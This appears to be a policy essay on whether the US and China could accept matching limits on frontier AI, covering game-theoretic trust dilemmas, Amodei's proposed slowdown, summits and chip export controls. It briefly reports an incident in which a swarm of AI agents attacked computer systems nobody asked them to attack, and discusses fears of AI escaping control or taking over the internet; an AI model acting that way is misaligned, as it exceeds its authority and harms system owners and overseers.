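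Partners make a bid for dominance less likely only if they can stop the strongest member from making one. Some of America's partners have influence over its AI industry, because Taiwanese factories using Dutch machines produce most of the advanced chips it needs. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could promise to stop supplying the United States if it broke its word to China. A cutoff would slow America's future growth but leave it the chips it already had. Both governments also depend on American protection, so China might doubt that they would carry out the threat.

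An international body would look less like a tool of one state. The UN Security Council can authorize the use of force, but the United States and China each have a veto, so it could not coerce either country without that country's consent. If they created a new body that could stop both programs, both would in effect have accepted a matching limit. A neutral body could still have the smaller role of judging whether B had met A's condition for ending its attacks.

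A state with no frontier AI program would have much less opportunity to dominate. Suppose such a state, C, disables B's data center. B might start out 90% confident that C's aims are limited, compared with 50% for A. If dominance seekers are more likely to strike by the same factor as in the earlier example, B's estimate would fall only to about 85%.

B would still have reason to resist, because A would gain the same lead as if it had attacked B, even if A had no part in C's decision. C's aims could therefore be believable and B could still fear domination. To relieve that fear, C would have to put similar pressure on A. In this case, B needs a limit on the leading program, whichever state does the coercing.

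### When is a matching limit necessary?

Two strategies in the RAND paper that Clark summarizes show how much the coercer's own program matters. Under "Dominance", the United States would lead AI development and suppress other countries' programs. Under "Deterrence", it would halt its own frontier development above certain thresholds and use all its national power to prevent foreign programs or, if necessary, destroy them. A country whose data center had just been bombed would have trouble telling these strategies apart unless it could verify the halt. The paper recommends keeping American options open. That may be sensible, but it would give a rival no reason to rule out dominance.

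B could believe that A's aims are limited even if A did not accept a matching limit. B could feel safe if A could not gain a decisive advantage or could not use one, or if B could withstand it. And some limits on A's development would still let it gain an advantage. Parrack argues that the United States can tolerate slower frontier research because it could keep deploying AI and retain its lead in compute. That would make the slowdown easier for Washington to accept but less reassuring to Beijing.

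For now, A has few good substitutes for a limit. It could soon change its model specifications, pass a law or promise not to strike again, but a later government could reverse any of these. The stronger measures either need technology that nobody has built or would require A to give up much of the control it hoped to keep by avoiding a limit.

A matching limit therefore comes closest to being necessary when A may soon gain a decisive advantage and B has no reliable way to retaliate. If B had nuclear weapons and expected AI progress to be slow, it might accept other assurances instead, such as a fair condition for ending the attacks, a promise not to repeat them, and help with its defenses. But if B feared that A would lose control of its AI, no promise about how A would use it could replace a limit on building it.

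## Would governments accept matching limits on their own AI?

Even when only a limit on building would reassure B, A's government still has to agree to one. Its decision will depend partly on how much the limit covers and partly on things A does not control, such as what B and other countries do in the meantime.

### What restraint would cost

The most obvious drawback of matching limits is that they would delay whatever A hoped to gain from better AI. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a one-year halt could mean up to another year of deaths from those diseases.

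Governments would give up less under a narrower limit. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, because military and civilian systems look nearly the same and both armies and businesses will use them widely. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence alone, since no economy depends on a system that nobody has built. But an enforceable limit may have to cover more than superintelligence. For example, the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would stop companies from repeating training runs they have already completed.

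A would also worry that B was cheating, since no inspection system can yet rule out a secret project. It would fear, too, that a third country would keep advancing its AI while A and B did not.

Private firms do most AI development in the United States, and a firm that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei wants frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, but he notes that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law, for example, generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A president who helped them coordinate would also face the complaint in the title of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

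Finally, a later government might reverse course, as has already happened with American chip policy. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in January 2025, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded most of it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's bulletin *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If B expects A's limit to last only until the next election, the limit constrains A just as much, but A gains much less trust from it.

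### When a state fears its own program

A gives up less by stopping if it thinks its own AI might escape control, but it may still choose to build. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers every result of that as disastrous as losing control. Building therefore carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back a 20% risk, so the United States builds, even though it believes doing so could cause human extinction.

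A change in either number could reverse the decision. If American leaders thought their own program had a 30% chance of escaping control, they would do better to stop even without a promise from China. If they still put that chance at 10%, an agreement that cut the risk of a Chinese system from 20% to 5% would be enough to make stopping the better choice. But if there were also an 8% chance that a third country would build such a system, the risk of holding back would be about 13%, and the United States would build.

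This gives a state that sincerely fears frontier AI another reason to keep building it. B can make it easier for A to stop by letting A see that B has stopped.

The example leaves out war, which Katzke and Futerman consider one of the main dangers of a race. They cite a war game in which the countries that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. If building carried a 15% risk of a disastrous war on top of the 10% risk of losing control, the total risk would be about 24%, and the United States would prefer to hold back. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on much the same calculation.

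### The case for mutual restraint

People who think a race is inevitable often have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does. This model appears in the title of RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject payoffs of this kind.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, as does a commentary in Fortune (2026). Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter who doubts the others will go after the rabbit.

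They give these payoffs to illustrate the game:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

A state that wins the race alone gets only 2, because it still risks a war, loss of control and the collapse of its own political system. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

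The game has two stable outcomes, both states holding back or both racing, because in either case neither state gains by changing course alone. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. If *p* is the chance that the rival is holding back, a state has an expected payoff of 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation.

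Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue, in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

### Where the model fails

The 11% threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman make being left behind only one point worse than a mutual race, and make winning alone far worse than mutual restraint. A government that disagreed with either judgment would need much more confidence in its rival:

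| Payoffs | Confidence needed that the rival is holding back |
|---|---|
| As in *The Manhattan Trap* | 11% |
| Winning alone is worth 9 | 50% |
| Being left behind is worth −50 | 86% |
| Winning alone is worth 12 | No confidence is enough |

In the last row, the trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma. A state that expects to win decisively and survive the win will race even if it is certain that its rival has stopped. In the third row, the state would gladly hold back but needs better inspections than anyone can now provide. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

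Katzke and Futerman also assume that states mainly want to survive, not to expand or dominate. They make this assumption explicitly because people who call for a race usually defend it as protection against China, and they want to show that the argument fails even if states are motivated by survival. But B can't assume this about A, because B is trying to find out whether A wants to dominate.

The model supports the idea that B could test A's aims by offering a joint halt with inspections. With the original payoffs, if A had struck B and was certain that B had stopped training, A would get 10 by stopping too and only 2 by continuing. If A continued anyway, it would have to expect more from winning alone than Katzke and Futerman assume.

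The strike may make winning alone more attractive to A. With B a year further behind, A can be more careful with its own systems and has less reason to fear losing. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer a race is, because cooperation can then help both powers obtain transformative AI at about the same time and preserve the balance between them. By that reasoning, A would be most willing to accept a matching limit before the strike.

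### Amodei's plan to slow down

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, asked the industry to restrain itself. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

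His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

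Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each generation of models safe, and he thinks a coordinated slowdown could allow this while keeping the American lead. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also proposes laws that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

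Amodei's plan would eventually ask China to slow down too, and to let others check that it had. In the meantime, he wants Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centers, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). His sequel describes the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

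China would therefore be slowing down from second place, with the restrictions still in force. Salib thinks China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently second (*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay as further proof that the United States seeks technological hegemony, although Amodei does not speak for the American government. President Trump had told reporters that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins", and played down the need to slow AI, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

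### Two summits and a chip rule

At a three-day meeting in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, hold an AI dialogue in November and improve crisis communication between their armed forces, according to an Associated Press report, ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). The channel might keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both believe AI is valuable for global competition.

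A few days after Xi left, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and not legally binding. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

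On November 16, the day Trump left for Asia to see Xi again, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. China already could not buy the best American chips, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. The department said the new rule would stop companies from using these remote rentals to get around existing restrictions, according to another Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

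According to Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a license under the rule to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of computing power. That is roughly the capacity of 760 H100s, less than 1% of what Epoch AI estimates for China's Horinger site. Data centers that already provide that much have 90 days to get a license. The rule also adds license requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

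The rule, which cut Chinese companies off from some AI, took effect on November 19. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that day, and Chinese officials took part in talks on AI. The timing may have had more to do with American politics than with the summit. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese businesswoman whose former company is suspected of diverting chips to China, and many members of Congress wanted tougher controls. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China.

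Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

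A state seeking dominance could easily accept that agreement, because it could develop any system it liked as long as a person gave the final order. Governments may have wanted the rule anyway. Brookings describes an earlier understanding between the two countries' leaders in which each side had its own reasons for restraint and the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Such agreements can make accidents less likely, but they are weak evidence of how much either country would give up to reassure the other.

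### Does any American limit match the controls?

Export controls are much milder coercion than sabotage. They destroy no hardware and kill nobody, and China can respond by making its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best American chips it is allowed to buy, because it was building up its own supply. Still, the controls are meant to slow a rival's frontier AI. Morrison Foerster describes them as part of a larger effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier models.

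The United States has not accepted a matching limit. The September accord covers how companies manage risks but doesn't limit the chips they may own or the models they may train. Anthropic's evaluators make one company easier to watch, but they don't limit what it builds. Amodei's proposed legal limit on the speed of self-improvement would come closer if Congress enacted it, though American companies could still buy chips that Chinese companies can't.

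Washington says openly that it wants to stay ahead of China, and so do some of the people who want AI to slow down. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China's Communist Party close the gap. Because the controls have no stated end point, China can't tell from them whether the United States wants only to lead or is making a bid for dominance.

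Some people see no need for the United States to offer more. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that Americans have a national security interest in AI safety even if they neither trust China nor slow their own AI development. That is a reasonable basis for an incident channel, but it would not help much if the United States wanted China to stop a particular project, because China would still have to consider what American companies would do next.

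Salib thinks the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that limits both sides. Export controls suit this better than bombs do, because a government can ease them gradually as its rival complies and restore them if the rival cheats. But Washington would have to be willing to trade the controls away, and Amodei and much of Congress want to keep or tighten them. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs as the main unfinished business.
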